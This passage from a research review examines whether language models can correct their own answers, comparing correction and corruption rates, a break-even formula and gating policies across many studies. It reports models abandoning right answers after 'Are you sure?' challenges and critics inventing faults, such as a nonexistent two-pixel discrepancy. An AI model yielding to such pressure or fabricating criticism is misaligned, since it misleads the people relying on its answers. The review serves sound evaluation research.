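| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Self-checking failed mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct solutions. In a separate test of its judgment, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. When GPT-4 rejected a correct solution during self-checking, the loop discarded it and continued until it ran out of rounds, usually ending on a worse one. In ordinary Blocksworld, GPT-4 rejected only 15 percent of correct plans, and self-checking raised its score by 15 points.

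The criticisms were also often wrong. In one colouring, three pairs of connected points each shared a colour. GPT-4 identified one of these pairs, missed the other two and objected to a fourth pair that was not connected. In Game of 24, it sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

Like an answer key, the verifier protects right answers, but it needs only the rules of the puzzle, not a known solution. Its gains are therefore realistic in a working system wherever such a program exists.

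Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of criticism matters little, because GPT-4 did about as well when the software repeated the original question until the verifier accepted an answer. Their results support this for three of the puzzles but not for Blocksworld, where naming the first faulty move raised the score from 60 to 87 percent, while even 25 fresh attempts reached only 72 percent. Accurate criticism can help a lot when the model can act on it.

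### Fair and unfair tests

Although unaided correction often fails, many papers report success. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed this literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found that much of the success came from the design of the tests. They call a test unrealistic if it uses information that nobody would have in practice, such as the answer key. Their examples include the tests of Reflexion and of RCI Prompting, which Huang and colleagues re-examined. They call a test unfair if the method could work in practice but the first attempt had worse instructions or resources than the revision.

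Huang and colleagues give Self-Refine as one example of an unfair test. Some of its prompts for first drafts described the task badly or included examples with the wrong labels, while its prompts for feedback were accurate. They measured the effect on a task where the model had to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt did not clearly tell the model to use every concept, and GPT-3.5 included 53.0 percent of them in its first draft and 61.1 percent after refinement. When they added a sentence asking for all the concepts, the first draft included 81.8 percent, and refinement reduced this to 75.1 percent. The apparent benefit of refinement on this task came from telling the model to use every concept.

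Kamoi and colleagues apply the same standard to outside tools. A comparison is unfair if the model may search the web only when revising, because the model could have searched before answering. Running code after the first draft is fair, since there is no program to run until the model has written one.

A fair test of whether a method is worth using must also account for how many responses it requires. Huang and colleagues repeated the debate procedure of Du and colleagues on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and compared it with a majority vote over independent answers. With nine responses per problem, debate scored 83.0 percent and the vote 88.2. Debate did better than a single answer, which scored 76.7, but reading the other agents' answers apparently added nothing beyond what a majority vote achieved with the same number of responses.

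Formatting can also distort both positive and negative results. Grading software marks a correct answer wrong if it isn't in the expected format, so it counts a revision that only fixes the format as a correction and one that only breaks the format as a new error. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separated these cases from real changes of answer in small and medium-sized models. The real changes had a small and stable effect, and format accounted for nearly all of the swing between gains and losses. Some published losses may therefore be weak evidence that revision harms reasoning.

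After setting aside the unrealistic and unfair tests, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which prompting alone produced successful self-correction on general tasks. They make an exception for tasks where checking is unusually easy, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check each name with a separate question. They also accept that large-scale training and reliable outside feedback can make correction work.

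They include Game of 24 among the easy tasks, since anyone can check whether an expression equals 24. But GPT-4 rejected about a fifth of correct expressions in the experiment by Stechly and colleagues. A language model may struggle to check answers that are easy to check with a calculator, so developers need to measure the model's own error rate at checking.

Kamoi and colleagues identify writing feedback as the bottleneck, because models usually revise well once they have reliable comments. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) finds instead that the weakest step varies with the task and the model, and that a model prompted with its own earlier answer behaves much as if it were answering from scratch. The people in its matched comparison did benefit from revising.

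### Why models abandon right answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, looked for the cause of these reversals. They asked models 3,270 yes-or-no questions and followed every answer with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." The table shows results for six of the models, as percentages. The last column can be calculated from the other three because changing a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question always makes it right.

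| Model | Right at first | Right after the challenge | Right answers made wrong | Wrong answers made right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 7.9 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 84.1 | 79.2 | 11.3 | 29 |
| o1-preview | 83.6 | 78.7 | 13.2 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 78.2 | 69.0 | 28.5 | 60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.6 | 62.5 | 34.0 | 52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 49.2 | 58.8 | 68 |

Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so the models had some ability to tell the two apart. They still lost accuracy because they started with many more right answers than wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B changed most of its right answers and most of its wrong ones, and its accuracy ended close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

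Zhang and colleagues estimated which answer the Llama models favoured at each layer of the network. In Llama-3-8B, "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong." produced very similar patterns, with an average difference of 0.0186 on a scale where zero means identical. This is fairly direct evidence that the model processed a neutral question much like a statement that it had made an error. The technique requires access to a model's internal workings, so they could not apply it to OpenAI's models.

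A different method compares the influence of each part of the conversation by deleting some words from the prompt and measuring how much the probability of the model's answer changes. When a model abandoned a right answer, the request to reconsider usually had more influence than the original question. Repeating the question after the request reduced the share of right answers that GPT-4o abandoned from 11.3 to 6.0 percent.

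*Not One Belief* (2026) separated the effect of telling a model it is wrong from the effect of naming another answer. On short factual questions, naming another answer accounted for almost all of the influence. Challenges without an alternative still led models to abandon some right answers, but did not lead them to correct wrong ones. A critic that proposes a specific correction may therefore be especially risky when the correction is wrong.

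Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on a few examples in which the model kept a right answer after a challenge. Four were enough to stop Llama-3.1-8B from abandoning any right answers. But its accuracy after the challenge was 70.3 percent, only 0.7 points above its first attempt, so it was fixing almost none of its errors. The model seems to have learned simply to keep its first answer. Kumar and colleagues got a similar result when they trained a model to imitate good corrections.

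The losses were larger on some tasks with many steps. In the simulated household ALFWorld, GPT-4o completed 35.1 percent of tasks at first and 14.2 percent after reconsidering. In one task, an agent put two pillows on a sofa by carrying them one at a time, then failed on the second attempt because it tried to pick up both at once, which the simulator does not allow. OpenAI's o1-mini also wrote about three times as many "think" steps in some failed household runs as in normal ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to human-like biases, including overthinking and perfectionism. A simpler possible explanation for the extra steps is that agents keep going for longer when they are already failing.

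### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found signs that better models are worse at fixing their mistakes. Li gave three models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and asked each to recheck its wrong answers. DeepSeek, the most accurate, corrected 5 of its 30 errors (17 percent). GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of 168 (27 percent), and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 43 of 148 (29 percent).

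Li's explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Weak models often get the arithmetic wrong, which they can fix by recalculating, while strong models are more likely to misunderstand the problem and may repeat the misunderstanding when they check. In Li's data, calculation errors made up 62 percent of GPT-3.5's errors and 22 percent of DeepSeek's. If this pattern holds generally, unaided checking will become less useful as models improve, because there will be more right answers that checking could change to wrong ones, and the remaining errors will be harder to fix.

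The evidence for this is weak. With only 30 errors, DeepSeek's true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 35 percent, a range that includes both of the other models' rates. Each model also classified its own errors, which is the ability in question. The 44, 33 and 22 percent shares that Li reports for DeepSeek cannot all come from 30 errors, though they would fit a sample of nine. The hypothesis is plausible, but it needs a larger test in which humans classify the errors.

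Li's results do show that noticing an error and fixing it are separate abilities. GPT-3.5 recognized 82 percent of its wrong solutions as wrong but corrected only 27 percent. Claude 3 Haiku recognized 10 percent and corrected 29 percent, probably because it sometimes reached the right answer by solving the problem again. GPT-3.5 and Claude corrected fewer errors when they first had to say where the error was. Li writes that this step hurt all three models, but DeepSeek corrected eight errors with it and five without it.

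Snorkel AI's *The self-critique paradox* (2025) describes a test with more recent models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini. Each model attempted 50 visual reasoning tasks and then went through five rounds of critique and revision. On tasks where the model had started with at least 75 percent accuracy, Claude's average fell from 98.1 to 56.9 percent and o4-mini's from 94.2 to 78.4. In one case, the critic reported a two-pixel discrepancy that did not exist, and the model changed its correct "yes" to "no". On tasks that the models had failed completely, critique raised accuracy from zero to 60 percent for Claude and to 20 percent for o4-mini.

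Snorkel AI, a data company, published this test as a short blog post. The sample is small, and the gains on failed tasks come from only three improved tasks for Claude and one for o4-mini. A task that scored zero also can't get worse. The losses on easy tasks are better supported, since eight tasks got worse for Claude and five for o4-mini, and none improved for either. Snorkel AI recommends no critique on easy tasks and three to five rounds on hard ones, but this requires telling easy tasks from hard ones before knowing the answers.

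### The defenders' reply

Defenders object that many of these experiments used old models, bare prompts and no tools. The age of the models is a serious limitation for Huang and colleagues and for Stechly and colleagues, whose newest models date from 2023. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that newer models may change the size of the effect Huang and colleagues found. Li also used older models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku. The objection is weaker against Zhang and colleagues, who found losses in the reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, and against Snorkel AI's test. But Zhang and colleagues saw fewer reversals when they tried a later version of GPT-4o on a few questions by hand, and results on models from 2025 and 2026 vary widely by task.

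The strongest evidence for the objection about prompts comes from *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, on Blocksworld without an outside verifier. The prompt told the model to look up each move's requirements, check that they held and write out the resulting state. If the model judged the plan wrong, it tried again, up to ten times. Its score rose from 49.8 to 85.5 percent, and to 89.3 percent when it judged each plan five times and took a majority vote. With a perfect verifier, it reached 91.5 percent. On Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4's score had fallen from 4 percent to zero, Gemini's rose from 22.3 to 37.8 percent.

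The method worked because the model rarely rejected a correct plan, whereas GPT-4 had rejected nearly all correct plans in Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also gained more than 20 points each on ordinary Blocksworld, so the result isn't limited to Gemini. The detailed instructions were essential, since a general request to verify the plan raised accuracy on a related set of puzzles by only 1.4 points.

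This counters the claim that models cannot usefully check their own plans. It is weaker evidence about graph colouring or Game of 24, which Bohnet and colleagues did not test, and it does not overturn the findings on arithmetic and factual questions. Bohnet and colleagues distinguish planning from the reasoning tasks that Huang and colleagues used, because a planning problem comes with explicit rules for checking each step, which a yes-or-no question about history lacks.

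In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 both became less accurate when asked to correct their own answers without outside help, even though the prompts were fair and the models ran without random sampling. These results conflict with the claim in *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) that unaided correction works under those two conditions.

Huang and colleagues largely agree with the objection about tools. They recommend using test results, search engines and calculators whenever they are available, and they criticize revision without them. Outside evidence can also mislead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a test with the wrong expected value can push an agent further from correct code with every revision.

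## The case for checking only when it pays

GPT-4 changed some right answers to wrong ones when it reviewed its school arithmetic, while Gemini 1.5 Pro solved far more Blocksworld puzzles when it reviewed its plans. Supporters of the third position see these results as compatible, since a check can fix some answers and break others. They recommend measuring both effects before making the check routine, and *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) explains how.

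The developer grades each answer before and after the check with the same pass-or-fail rule, then counts how many went from wrong to right and how many went from right to wrong. The change in accuracy gives only the difference between these counts, so GPT-4's correction rate on school arithmetic can't be calculated from the published totals. A check that fixes ten answers and breaks ten leaves accuracy unchanged, but it would be useful if the developer could find a way to protect the answers that were already right.

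### The break-even condition

Let p₀ be the share of answers that are right before the check, and p₁ the share that are right afterwards. Wrong answers make up 1 − p₀ of the total, and the check fixes a share c of them, which adds (1 − p₀)c to accuracy. Right answers make up p₀, and the check breaks a share γ of them, which subtracts p₀γ. The overall change is

p₁ − p₀ = (1 − p₀)c − p₀γ

This is true of any set of answers graded before and after, because it only counts them. Accuracy rises when the first term is larger than the second, or equivalently when

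c > γp₀/(1 − p₀)

Liu and Meng (2026) independently derived the same condition in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*. The multiplier p₀/(1 − p₀) is the number of right answers for each wrong one. The correction rate must therefore be more than 3 times the corruption rate at 75 percent accuracy, and more than 19 times at 95 percent.

Suppose a check fixes 30 percent of wrong answers and breaks 5 percent of right ones. If a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, the check fixes 12 of the 40 wrong answers and breaks 3 of the 60 right ones, so accuracy rises to 69 percent. If the model gets 90 right, the same check fixes 3 and breaks an average of 4.5, so accuracy falls to 88.5 percent. The table gives the results for other starting accuracies. All values except the multiplier are percentages.

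| Accuracy before the check | Multiplier | Correction rate needed if γ is 5% | Accuracy after the check if c is 30% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 1 | 5 | 62.5 |
| 60 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 69.0 |
| 75 | 3 | 15 | 78.8 |
| 90 | 9 | 45 | 88.5 |
| 95 | 19 | 95 | 91.8 |
| 99 | 99 | impossible | 94.4 |

The same check is therefore more likely to lower the accuracy of a better model. At 95 percent accuracy, a check that breaks more than 1 in 19 right answers lowers accuracy even if it fixes every error. This may explain some of the disagreement between supporters and critics, since a check that fixes and breaks answers at the same rates could help a weak model on a hard test and harm a strong model on an easy one.

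But a more accurate model may also be better at checking, so its corruption rate may fall as its accuracy rises. Researchers have to measure whether this happens, because it can't be derived from the formula.

### Rates on different tasks

Stav and colleagues report how often five models changed wrong answers to right ones, and right answers to wrong ones, when they revised without outside feedback. The table converts some of their results into correction and corruption rates. The SAT task is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. BBEH is a set of hard reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions. All figures are percentages.

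| Task and model | Right at first | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Correction rate needed | Right after revision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SAT, Mistral Large | 34.6 | 49.7 | 6.1 | 3.2 | 65.0 |
| SAT, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| BBEH multiple choice, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.0 | 25.0 | 3.5 | 18.3 | 85.1 |
| BBEH multiple choice, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0 | 19.6 | 37.9 | 20.4 | 34.5 |
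| Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 12.4 | 77.3 | 9.6 | 13.5 |

A strong model can still gain from checking its answers, as Gemini did on SAT. It started at 97 percent accuracy, where the multiplier is 32, but it kept every right answer and corrected every wrong one. A model can test a proposed solution to a logic formula one clause at a time, which probably helps it avoid changing right answers.

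Claude Haiku 4.5 changed more than three-quarters of its right answers on Humanity's Last Exam to wrong ones, yet its score rose 2.5 points because it had few right answers to lose. The gain was not statistically significant. Accuracy of 11 percent on multiple-choice questions is also close to guessing, so the model may have been replacing one guess with another.

Stav and colleagues also had two AI models rate how easy it was to verify answers to each BBEH task. Tasks rated easier to verify tended to gain more from revision, with a rank correlation of 0.65. This supports the view that developers can roughly predict where revision will help, although the ratings are only estimates by language models.

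### What extra material does

The two rates also depend on what else is in the prompt. Reitich had two small open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, each solve 500 computer-generated arithmetic problems, then solve them again with the other model's worked solution in the prompt. The instructions did not ask the models to criticize or verify that solution.

Llama's accuracy fell from 83.8 to 67.4 percent when it saw Mistral's solutions. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones. Because so many of its answers were right to begin with, correcting all 81 wrong ones would not have made up for the 114 it lost. When Mistral saw Llama's solutions, its accuracy rose from 34.6 to 85.2 percent. It corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and lost only 10 of its 173 right ones.

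This is probably because Llama was much better at these problems, so its solutions were usually worth copying, unlike Mistral's. With Llama's help, Mistral scored only 1.4 points, or seven problems, higher than Llama had alone. A developer with both models could have got nearly the same result by using only Llama.

Reitich found a similar danger in programming. Llama 3.2 wrote programs for 960 short Python exercises, and 357 of the programs passed their tests. When Reitich asked the model to revise those 357, it broke 28. When the prompt also contained helper material written by Mistral, the model broke 100. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, because 83 programs broke only with the material and 11 broke only without it.

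This experiment measured only the harm from revision, because Reitich left out the 603 programs that had failed. To break even across all 960 exercises, revision would have had to repair 100 of those programs (about 17 percent) with the helper material, or 28 (about 5 percent) without it. Either seems achievable for a model that fails most of the time. But if a model's programs already work 95 percent of the time, a corruption rate of 28 percent would break far more programs than revision could repair.

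Even the order of the answers can affect which one a model picks. Reitich had Llama write four answers to each of 200 school arithmetic problems and had another model, Qwen 2.5, pick one. Qwen picked Llama's first answer, the baseline, 79 percent of the time when it was listed first, but only 28 percent of the time when Reitich shuffled the list. The rate fell because Qwen still tended to choose whatever came first.

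Shuffling raised the estimated correction rate from 25.5 to 34.9 percent and the corruption rate from 1.7 to 8.4 percent. It raised accuracy from 46 to 64 percent on 28 problems where the baseline was wrong and another answer was right, but lowered it from 72 to 59 percent on 81 problems where the answers differed and none improved on the baseline. Overall accuracy fell from 79.5 to 77 percent, a difference of only five problems, so a developer looking at overall accuracy alone might have concluded that order hardly mattered.

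A pair of rates therefore describes a particular model doing a particular task with a particular prompt. Reitich tested how well the rates carry over to new problems by measuring them on two batches of arithmetic and predicting the results on a third. When the third batch had the same mix of easy and hard problems, the prediction for Mistral with Llama's help was off by an average of 0.8 percentage points. When it contained problems of only one difficulty, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Measuring the rates separately for each difficulty level reduced that error to 3.8 points.

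Real tasks rarely come with a difficulty label. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, Reitich tried six features of the question, such as its length and how many numbers it contained, but they only weakly separated the cases where checking helped from those where it did harm. From the rates in the first two batches, Reitich could still predict that Mistral's solutions would harm Llama at every difficulty level. Leaving them out avoided an average loss of 20 points.

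### Repeating the check

Agents often go through several rounds of review. If the two rates stay constant, accuracy changes from round t to round t + 1 according to

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ + (1 − pₜ)c − pₜγ

Accuracy stops moving when the check breaks as many answers as it fixes, which happens at

p* = c/(c + γ)

With c = 0.30 and γ = 0.05, this is 0.30/0.35, or about 85.7 percent. Subtracting p* from both sides of the first equation shows that the distance from this level shrinks by a factor of 1 − c − γ every round:

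pₜ = p* + (1 − c − γ)ᵗ(p₀ − p*)

In the example, the factor is 0.65, so each round removes about a third of the remaining distance. The table shows the percent accuracy of a weak and a strong model over ten rounds.

| Rounds | Starting at 60% | Starting at 90% |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 60.0 | 90.0 |
| 1 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| 2 | 74.9 | 87.5 |
| 3 | 78.7 | 86.9 |
| 5 | 82.7 | 86.2 |
| 10 | 85.4 | 85.8 |

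Both models end up at nearly the same accuracy. The weak model gains 9 points from the first round but only 1.6 from the fifth, which costs at least as much to run. The strong model loses accuracy in every round. Because p* is also the starting accuracy at which a single check breaks even, the mathematical model implies that a check that lowers accuracy on the first pass will keep lowering it on later passes.

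Yang, Zhang and colleagues derived this model in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) and tested it with eight language models on eight sets of questions. They estimated the rates from one round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions closely matched the measured accuracy. With Llama3-8B, they also set the starting accuracy artificially at levels from zero to 100 percent, and accuracy always converged to about the same value. They had introduced the two rates in *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), which calls c the "critique score" and 1 − γ the "confidence level".

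The formula also explains why experiments with an answer key look so favourable. With the key, γ is zero and p* is 100 percent, however small the correction rate. Yang and colleagues confirmed that accuracy climbed towards 100 percent when a key was used.

### When the rates change between rounds

Yang and colleagues used a procedure that makes constant rates more likely. In each round, the prompt contained only the question and the model's latest answer. Many agents' prompts instead include the whole history of drafts and criticism, as in Self-Refine, so the prompt in the tenth round is very different from the first. Yang and colleagues also did not test revision with outside feedback.

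Constant rates are also a poor assumption when some errors are much easier to fix than others. Suppose half of a model's errors are slips, which each round of checking fixes 60 percent of the time, and half are misunderstandings, which checking never fixes. The first round corrects 30 percent of the errors. Because most of the slips are then gone, the second round corrects only 17 percent of the original errors that remain, and the third corrects 8 percent. A forecast based on the first round would greatly overestimate how many errors later rounds fix.

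Li's results are mixed on whether repeated rechecks keep fixing errors at the same rate. If the rate from a single recheck had held for three rounds, GPT-3.5 would have fixed about 61 percent of its errors, and Li reports 68 percent. Claude 3 Haiku would have fixed about 64 percent, and Li reports 61 percent. DeepSeek would have fixed about 42 percent, but it fixed 20 percent in the first round and none after that, though it had few errors to correct.

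The corruption rate can change too. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) compares repeated revision on open-ended and multiple-choice questions. On open-ended questions, models fixed many errors in the first few rounds, but then their answers drifted, and they changed right answers to wrong ones at an increasing rate. On multiple-choice questions, they rarely changed a wrong answer. Accuracy in both formats generally levelled off after one or two rounds.

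Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, found that models also revise more on harder material. Asked to review its work, GPT-4.1 changed 10 percent of its answers to hard competition math problems and 22 percent of its answers to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy on GPQA fell from 66.5 to 64.5 percent. About a third of the revised GPQA answers were right, which should have raised accuracy by more than 7 points, so about 9 percent of all its GPQA answers must have gone from right to wrong or become unreadable to the grading software. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that less than 2 percent of revisions changed an answer that had been right.

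Nilayam and colleagues instead emphasize the share of changed answers that were wrong, which was more than half in all 14 combinations of model, test and method that they analysed. They conclude that extra rounds cannot improve accuracy unless this share falls. But accuracy can rise even when most changed answers are wrong, because replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy the same. In debates on AIME competition problems, 84 percent of GPT-4.1's changed answers were wrong, yet accuracy rose from 36.7 to 45.2 percent. Most of that gain came in the first round of debate, possibly because the majority vote selected answers that were already right.

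Combined checks are also harder to predict, because the second check may affect answers differently depending on how they reached it. Reitich tested a chain in which Mistral solved a problem, solved it again after seeing Llama's solution, and Qwen then verified and fixed the result. Multiplying the average rates for the two steps gave a prediction for pairs of linear equations that was off by 12 points. Using separate rates for each type of problem reduced the error to 1.7 points.

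### Breaking fewer answers and fixing more

If a check doesn't improve accuracy, a developer can try to lower its corruption rate or raise its correction rate. Liu and Meng found that lowering the corruption rate can be fairly easy. They tested seven models on GSM8K, competition mathematics and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. Repeated self-correction raised accuracy by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6, and left o4-mini unchanged. The other four models, including GPT-5, got worse.

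GPT-4o mini lost 6.2 points while changing about 2 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. A single round at that rate could lower its score by at most about 2 points, so the loss must have built up over several rounds. When Liu and Meng used a prompt that asked the model to verify its answer first, it stopped changing right answers to wrong ones and gained 0.2 points. The same prompt made almost no difference to models that already kept their right answers. This is good evidence that the loss came from changing right answers to wrong ones.

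The gain was tiny because the prompt stopped the harm without helping the model find more errors. Liu and Meng think that raising the correction rate probably requires further training. Zhang and colleagues got much the same result when they trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep its right answers. If a check only returns the first answer, skipping it saves compute.

In the tests by Liu and Meng, a corruption rate of 0.5 percent separated the models that got worse from those that did not. This limit makes sense for strong models on easy tests, because a model that is 95 percent accurate and fixes 10 percent of its errors can break only about 0.5 percent of its right answers before its accuracy falls. But it is not a general rule, since Mistral Large broke 6 percent of its right answers on the logic formulas and still gained 30 points.

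A better check can raise the correction rate without spoiling many more right answers. *BiVerify* (2026) compares three ways of verifying mathematical answers, starting from the same 543 right and 647 wrong answers. ProgCo, an existing method that checks answers with programs, fixed 9.4 percent of the wrong answers and broke 3.7 percent of the right ones. The paper's new method fixed 40.3 percent and broke 4.1 percent, for a net gain of 239 right answers, compared with 41 for ProgCo.

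If these rates stayed the same, that check would still lower the accuracy of any model that started above about 91 percent. A model that started at 95 percent would lose nearly 2 points.

*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) splits the correction rate for claims about molecular formulas into how often errors were caught and how often caught errors were repaired. The verifier caught 82 percent of the wrong claims, and the model repaired 97 percent of those once it had the reference value, for an overall correction rate of about 80 percent. That rate predicts a drop in errors from 22 to 4.5 percent of claims, and the measured result was about 4 percent. False alarms did negligible damage here, probably because a model given the correct value is unlikely to change a claim that already matches it.

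Without a reference value, noticing errors may not be enough to improve accuracy. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an experiment in which a second attempt repaired only about 12 percent of the wrong answers that a detector had flagged and broke about three-quarters of the right answers it had flagged by mistake. At those rates, retrying would raise accuracy only if at least 85.9 percent of the flagged answers were wrong. The actual share was 87.6 percent, so there was almost nothing to gain. Doubling the repair rate would have raised accuracy by an estimated 5 points.

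Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Verification Hurts*, had three open models answer questions about company finances from supplied reports. They split each answer into the separate facts it had to state, such as a sales figure for the right year. A general request to check and revise the answer recovered 8.1 percent of the missing facts and damaged 6.7 percent of the correct ones. At those rates, a check recovers more facts than it damages only if the draft has fewer than about 55 percent of the required facts right. A narrower instruction can raise the recovery rate and lower the damage rate.

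In one draft, two figures were swapped between columns of a table. The general check confirmed that both numbers appeared in the report but did not correct the swap. Guo and colleagues' own method has the model check which value belongs in which column, points it to the relevant sentence and table cells, and lets it change only those values. It also leaves a draft alone when revision seems unlikely to help. Overall, the method recovered 14.6 percent of the missing facts and damaged 2.1 percent of the correct ones. At those rates, gains and losses would cancel out if about 87 percent of the facts were already correct. In further tests, most of the improvement came from pointing to the evidence and limiting the edits.

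The results were more mixed when models chose between engineering designs. In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) asked 13 recent models to choose the best design for a computer system, using a simulator with a deliberate flaw. The flaw changed which design the simulator recommended in half of the 58 problems. The models then had to review their choices and name any flaw that mattered, without new evidence. The review helped the strongest models return to good recommendations that they had wrongly rejected, while several other models made new errors. Even with models from late 2026, then, a developer cannot assume that a review will help.

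### Counting the cost

The break-even condition accounts for accuracy but not for the compute that checking uses. In the example with c = 0.30 and γ = 0.05, a model that starts at 60 percent accuracy gains one right answer for every 11 checks. A model that starts at 80 percent gains one for every 50, although each check uses the same amount of compute. Guo and colleagues' method had better rates than the general check, but it used an average of 5,343 extra tokens per question, 56 percent more.

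The condition also gives equal weight to fixing an answer and breaking one. But breaking a program that customers already use may do far more harm than repairing an unused one does good. A developer who considers a broken answer w times as bad as a fixed answer is good can multiply the right-hand side of the condition by w. With w = 3, the check in the example is no longer worth running at 75 percent accuracy, where it would otherwise have added almost 4 points.

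## Can a system tell in advance which answers need checking?

In the earlier example, a check that fixed 30 percent of wrong answers and broke 5 percent of right ones lowered a model's accuracy from 90 to 88.5 percent. If it had run only on the wrong answers, accuracy would have risen to 93 percent. A gate is a rule for choosing which answers to check, meant to bring accuracy closer to that 93 percent. It can work only if something visible before the check separates right answers from wrong ones.

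### How a gate works

The simplest systems use the model's stated confidence to decide which answers to check. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes an agent in which the model gives each response a confidence score between 0 and 1 and explains its concerns. If the score is below a threshold, the software shows the model those concerns and asks for a new response that addresses them.

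Other gates use signals the model does not state. A model assigns a probability to every token it could write next, so the software can measure how strongly the model favoured the answer it gave. The software can also check the response for problems, such as being cut off or lacking a readable final answer. To combine such signals, a developer has the model answer a set of questions with known answers and revise its responses. The developer then uses the results to train a small statistical model that predicts from the first response whether revision will fix the answer or break it.

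Researchers usually grade a signal by its AUROC, which here is the probability that the signal ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

How good the signal must be depends on the break-even condition. Suppose the gate sends a share t of the wrong answers and a share f of the right ones for checking. If c and γ are the same for those answers as for the rest, accuracy changes from its starting level, p₀, by

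(1 − p₀)tc − p₀fγ

As *The Calibration Floor* shows, this is a gain when

t/f > p₀γ/((1 − p₀)c)

In the example above, the right-hand side is 1.5, so the gate must be more than 1.5 times as likely to select a wrong answer as a right one. A gate that selects 80 percent of the wrong answers and 20 percent of the right ones would turn the 1.5-point loss into a 1.5-point gain.

A useful gate must produce more right answers than either never revising or always revising. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 answers right, and revising all of them would fix 12 and break 7, leaving 75 right. A gate that allows four of the fixes and one of the breaks leaves 73 right, which is better than never revising, but the developer would do better to revise everything. A gate that allows nine fixes and two breaks leaves 77 right, which is better than either policy.

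*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Tianzhu Zhang, 2026) calculates a gate's gain over never revising as the number of fixes it allows minus the number of breaks it allows, and its gain over always revising as the number of breaks it blocks minus the number of fixes it blocks. Zhang also distinguishes gates from rules that generate the revision first and then choose between the two answers. Such a rule has more information, but it requires generating a revision for every answer.

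Reports of successful gating often leave out one of these comparisons. *CAMEL* (2026) uses a confidence gate in a reward model, a model trained to judge other models' responses. Reflection corrected more judgments than it spoiled, by 77 on one benchmark and 1,233 on a harder one. These totals show that reflection improved on the model's quick judgments, but not that reflecting only in doubtful cases was better than always reflecting.

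### A test on 29 open models

Zhang compared all three policies on 29 open models, using GSM8K, BoolQ and Corr2Cause. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a short passage, and Corr2Cause tests whether a model can tell if a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. The models revised their answers without outside evidence, and revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

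The net change in accuracy combines the answers that checking fixed with those it broke. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B fixed 381 wrong answers and broke 44 right ones, or 19 percent of those it had right at first, for a net gain of 25.5 points. On BoolQ, Llama-3.1-70B fixed 122 answers and broke 159, for a net loss of 1.1 points. A system that perfectly predicted which answers needed checking would have kept the 122 fixes without breaking any right answers, for a gain of 3.7 points.

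Zhang also tried five revision prompts on BoolQ with 11 models, keeping the first answers fixed. A neutral prompt told the model to change its answer only if the passage clearly contradicted it. Two prompts encouraged the model more strongly to keep its answer, and two encouraged it to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral prompt lowered it the least. As prompts pushed models harder to switch, harmful changes increased more than helpful ones. Zhang gives no margins of error for these averages, so small differences between the prompts may be due to chance.

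The gates had very uneven results. The table shows accuracy, in percent, for some of the settings.

| Task and model | Never revise | Always revise | Gate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| BoolQ, gpt-oss-20b | 82.5 | 84.1 | 85.1 |
| BoolQ, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 87.7 | 87.5 | 87.2 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| Corr2Cause, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.6 | 77.8 | 71.3 |
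| Corr2Cause, Qwen3-Coder-30B | 56.1 | 83.7 | 56.1 |

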